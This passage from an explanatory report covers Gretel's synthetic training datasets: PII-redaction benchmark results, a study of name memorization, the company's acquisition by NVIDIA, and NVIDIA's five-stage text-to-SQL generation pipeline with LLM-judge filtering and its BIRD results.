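*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the three datasets that dominate open work on redaction, including Gretel's, because each has its own list of labels, so a high score may show only that a tool follows that list. It also points out that none of the three uses real source documents. The version of Gretel's data described in the paper has about 5,600 samples, a tenth as many as the financial dataset, so it is probably the test portion.

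Gretel trained three sizes of GLiNER on the masking dataset, which it had generated with Navigator, and reports F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.95 on that dataset's test split. On *RedactionBench*, which has 200 hand-annotated documents, mostly based on real ones, no GLiNER model scored above 0.47. *RedactionBench* uses a different measure, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently do very well on documents like its training data and still do poorly on others.

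Even in the sample output on Gretel's model page, the model misses the date of a purchase order, although "date" is one of the 42 types it has to look for. It does find the customer number, the email address, both phone numbers and the parts of the address.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used the financial documents to test whether a model memorizes names that are irrelevant to its task. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 30,000 records to sort documents into 52 types, then gave it the 50 tokens that come before a name and had it continue the text.

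The model produced the right name 3,601 times after training, but it had already done so 3,402 times before training, so most of these names were easy to guess from the preceding text. The documents may repeat names, or the generator may have relied on stock names, like John Doe and Jane Smith in the timber record. In the same test on real German hospital letters, the model produced the right name only once before training and once after. The languages and documents differ, but the contrast suggests that Gretel's records are a poor substitute for private documents in research on memorization.

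In October 2025, former Gretel staff at NVIDIA released a larger dataset with 100,000 records and more than 55 types of personal information. *Nemotron PII* (Steier, Manoel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GLiNER model trained on it reached 92% recall and an F1 of 64%. Those figures imply a precision of about 49%, so roughly half of the model's detections were wrong.

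## How did Gretel come to supply training data, and what did its team build at NVIDIA?

Gretel started by making artificial copies of data that its customers already had. It began generating training data from scratch after ChatGPT created demand for it. NVIDIA bought the company in 2025, and former Gretel staff then built a second text-to-SQL dataset. One of NVIDIA's models scored 15 points higher on BIRD after training that included this dataset.

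### From private copies to data on request

Alex Watson, one of Gretel's founders, had previously run Amazon Macie, a service that finds sensitive data in customers' cloud storage. In BigDATAwire's *Gretel Keeps the Data Trail Hidden* (2022), Watson described teams waiting three weeks to six months for access to their own company's data. Gretel's software trained a model on the real records and used it to generate artificial ones with similar statistics but no real customers.

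This works only if the customer has enough data to learn from. The genetics company Illumina tried the software on data from 1,200 mice with more than 92,000 genetic markers. The artificial data kept the strong links between markers and traits on chromosomes 5 and 11, but also contained false links on chromosomes 8, 10 and 12. In their case study, the two companies blame the small sample, since they usually recommend at least 10,000.

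Navigator removed that requirement by letting customers describe a table without supplying any data. Gretel opened a test version in November 2023 and made the product generally available on 13 June 2024. Golshan told Goldman that before ChatGPT, the company "never really thought about the context of running out of data."

Gretel continued its older business alongside the new one, and Golshan said the company's work still typically began with a client's own patient, fraud or transaction data. Gretel also built differential privacy into Navigator. This technique adds random noise so that the output hardly depends on whether any one person's record was in the original data.

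Golshan next planned an exchange for synthetic data and models. A company would train a model on its private records, with mathematical guarantees that the records were safe, and others would pay to generate data from the model. A hospital, for example, could earn money from its patient records without handing them over. NVIDIA bought Gretel nine months later, and the news reports of the sale do not mention the exchange.

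Gretel had Data Designer in early preview by December 2024. Plushcap's *Build high-quality datasets for AI using Gretel Navigator Data Designer* mentions ready-made templates for text-to-SQL and text-to-Python data, the subjects of two of Gretel's free datasets.

### What the free datasets did for the paid product

Gretel said it published datasets to widen access to data, but it also openly used them as advertising. When it announced Navigator's general release, it said that developers had downloaded the text-to-SQL dataset more than 10,000 times since April. In Microsoft's model catalogue, Gretel listed its free datasets as examples of what Navigator could produce.

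Free datasets might attract customers by letting them judge the quality of Gretel's data, since they can't inspect the private data it made for others. Gretel did not say whether attracting customers was its main motive, or how many people who downloaded a dataset later bought anything. Gretel also wrote that the text-to-SQL dataset was "powering some of the world's leading foundation models", but didn't name any of them.

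### NVIDIA buys Gretel

Wired reported the purchase, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires Gretel for $320M+ to strengthen AI training tools* (2025), Wired put the price at nine figures and above Gretel's last valuation of $320 million, which means between $320 million and $1 billion.

CRN's *Nvidia Buys Synthetic Data Startup Gretel To Boost AI, LLMs* (2025) gives 19 March 2025 as the date NVIDIA completed the acquisition, though that may be the day the news broke. Gretel had about 80 employees, and NVIDIA reportedly planned to absorb the company. Neither company responded to CRN's request for comment.

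NVIDIA confirms the purchase in its staff profile of Alex Watson, who joined in 2025 "with the acquisition of Gretel". It is unclear how many of the 80 employees moved, but at least six of the people Gretel credited with building Navigator later worked at NVIDIA.

Around December 2025, NVIDIA released Data Designer as free, open-source software. In a Hacker News post copied by frontpage, Watson called it Gretel's core product and wrote that NVIDIA used it heavily to make training data for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open language models. Gretel had sold this technology, but NVIDIA can afford to give it away because it earns its money from chips, which people need to generate data and train models.

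### The second text-to-SQL dataset

*Engineering an Enterprise-Grade Text-to-SQL Dataset with NeMo Data Designer* describes a set of 96,500 records that Nathawani, Meyer and Van Segbroeck built at NVIDIA. All three had worked on Navigator, the system that generated the 2024 dataset. This time they published much more of the method, including shortened prompts, the filtering rules and a version of the pipeline that anyone can run.

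The pipeline has five stages:

1. A program draws the record's characteristics from fixed lists. These include the industry and topic, the difficulty, the SQL technique, the kind of messy data and the style of the question. Some draws limit others, so a healthcare record gets a healthcare topic and a beginner's record gets a basic technique.
2. A language model writes a one-sentence question that fits these characteristics and contains no SQL terms.
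3. A model writes the schema and sample data. It creates three to five relevant tables, one or two distractor tables, and three to five irrelevant columns in each table.
4. A model writes the query, using only tables and columns from the schema. It must clean up messy values and leave the distractors alone.
5. A program checks the syntax, and five LLM judges score the record.

The lists contain about 700 topics, 89 SQL techniques and 100 combinations of question style. Together they allow more than six million combinations, not counting the other characteristics, so the variety doesn't depend on how varied a model's output would be without them.

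For example, suppose the program draws insurance claims, a simple total, amounts of money stored as text, and a polite style. The question might be "Could you show me how much each clinic has billed?" The schema might have a `claims` table, a distractor called `claims_archive`, and an amount written as `$1,250`. The query has to turn such text into numbers before adding them up:

```sql
SELECT clinic_id,
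       SUM(CAST(REPLACE(REPLACE(amount, '$', ''), ',', '') AS REAL)) AS total
FROM claims
GROUP BY clinic_id;
```

The inner `REPLACE` removes the dollar sign, the outer one removes the comma, and `CAST` converts the result to a number. If the query removed only the dollar sign, SQLite would read `1,250` as 1, and the totals would be wrong without any error.

Nathawani and colleagues separated the three writing steps because a model that writes everything at once often refers to tables that don't exist. They put the question before the query, the reverse of the order in *OmniSQL*. Putting the question first probably makes the questions more natural but the queries harder to get right.

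### How the filter works

The pipeline generated 300,000 records and rejected 68% of them. The five judges assess the question, the query, the schema and its data, the cleaning of messy values, and the use of background knowledge. Together they give each record 15 scores from 0 to 4, and a record needs at least 3 on every score to pass.

A rule like this rejects many records even if each test is easy to pass. If a record had a 93% chance of passing each of the 15 tests independently, only about a third of records would pass them all. The 68% is not an error rate for the SQL, since some records may have failed because the question sounded unnatural or the query was hard to read. Nathawani and colleagues don't break down the rejections by cause.

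They acknowledge that the pipeline never checks whether a query returns the right answer. The syntax checker would accept the faulty clinic query, so only the judges could catch the mistake.

The team's next step is to run the queries and compare their results with a database of known answers. For the clinic question, the team would need a source for the correct total, such as a second query that a different model wrote independently.

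### What changed since 2024

| | Gretel's 2024 dataset | NVIDIA's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 training and 5,850 test examples | 96,500 records |
| Subjects | 100 domains | 60 industries with about 700 topics |
| Sample data | Two or three rows per table in the records Google prints | 5 to 10 rows per table |
| Distractor tables | Not an announced feature | One or two per record |
| Messy values | Not an announced feature | Added on purpose, such as dates stored as text |
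| SQL dialects | Not specified | SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL, with about 32,000 records each |
| Text besides the question | An explanation of the query | The model's reasoning before it wrote the query |

SQL dialects differ between database systems, so a query written in the wrong one may not run. Today's date, for example, is `date('now')` in SQLite but `CURRENT_DATE` in PostgreSQL. The pipeline avoids using today's date. For a question about the last 30 days, it counts back from the latest date in the table, so the answer doesn't depend on when someone runs the query.

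Snowflake's researchers also had to add sample rows and distractor tables to Gretel's records before they could use them. The new schemas are still small, with four to seven tables per record, even though Nathawani and colleagues justify the distractors by pointing out that a company's database may have 50 tables, many of them nearly identical.

### The result on BIRD

The technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA included the dataset in that model's supervised fine-tuning. According to Nathawani and colleagues, this raised the model's execution accuracy on BIRD from 26.77% to 41.80%, averaged over five runs. That is about 230 more correct answers on the 1,534 development questions, far too many to attribute to chance. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 38.25%.

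The gain is about ten times what Snowflake reported with Gretel's filtered records, but Nemotron started from a much lower score than Snowflake's model. Nemotron 3 Super is a general-purpose model, and even after the improvement it scored well below the best open models, which reached roughly 70% according to Nathawani and colleagues.

The new data also resembles the test more closely than Gretel's did. BIRD has messy values, schemas with several tables, and questions that require outside knowledge, and the pipeline is designed to produce all three. That fits what Rafiei and colleagues found about alignment. Some of the gain may also come from the model learning simpler things, such as returning only the query in the form the test expects, and sorting its earlier mistakes by cause would show how much.

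NVIDIA gives no results for versions of the dataset without distractors or messy values, so it's unclear which features helped. It also doesn't report training the same model on Gretel's 2024 records, which would directly test whether the new dataset is better. BIRD is the only benchmark in the comparison, although the team plans to add Spider 2.0 and LiveSQLBench.

### Data Designer's part in Nemotron

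NVIDIA uses Data Designer for much more than SQL. The tool has processed more than 2.5 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA has used it for both the initial training and later fine-tuning of Nemotron models. The table gives NVIDIA's figures for four skills.

| Skill | Synthetic data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 7,000 records | BrowseComp | 0% | 31.28% |
| Using tools over several turns | 2 million records | Multi-turn accuracy | 2.5% | 27% |
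| Writing SQL | 96,500 records | BIRD | 26.77% | 41.80% |
| Producing output in a set format | About 70 million tokens | JSONSchemaBench | 80.2% | 86.5% |

The models gained the most on skills they barely had before. A rise from 0% to 31% with only 7,000 records suggests that the model mostly learned how to operate a search tool and already had much of the reasoning the task requires. Where the model was already good, 70 million tokens of new data added 6.3 points.

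Data Designer's biggest contribution by volume is 140 billion tokens of science and mathematics material, about 2% of the models' initial training data. NVIDIA credits that material with gains of 3 to 5 points on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The Nemotron PII dataset that Steier and colleagues released also came from Data Designer.

### The Hugging Face deal

NVIDIA, which already has the team that made Gretel's datasets, may soon own the site that hosts them. On 3 September 2026, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). He promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that users wouldn't need NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 250 datasets.

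Owning Hugging Face would also give NVIDIA information that its competitors lack. The Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra points out in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) that NVIDIA could see which datasets customers download. That would help a team that builds datasets decide what to make next.

The US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department is also conducting a years-long antitrust investigation into NVIDIA's wider practices, according to Hess (2026) in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. The deal had not closed by 4 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face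 Deal* (2026) reported that NVIDIA still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

Whatever happens to the deal, people who have a copy of the text-to-SQL dataset can keep using and sharing it, because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms.
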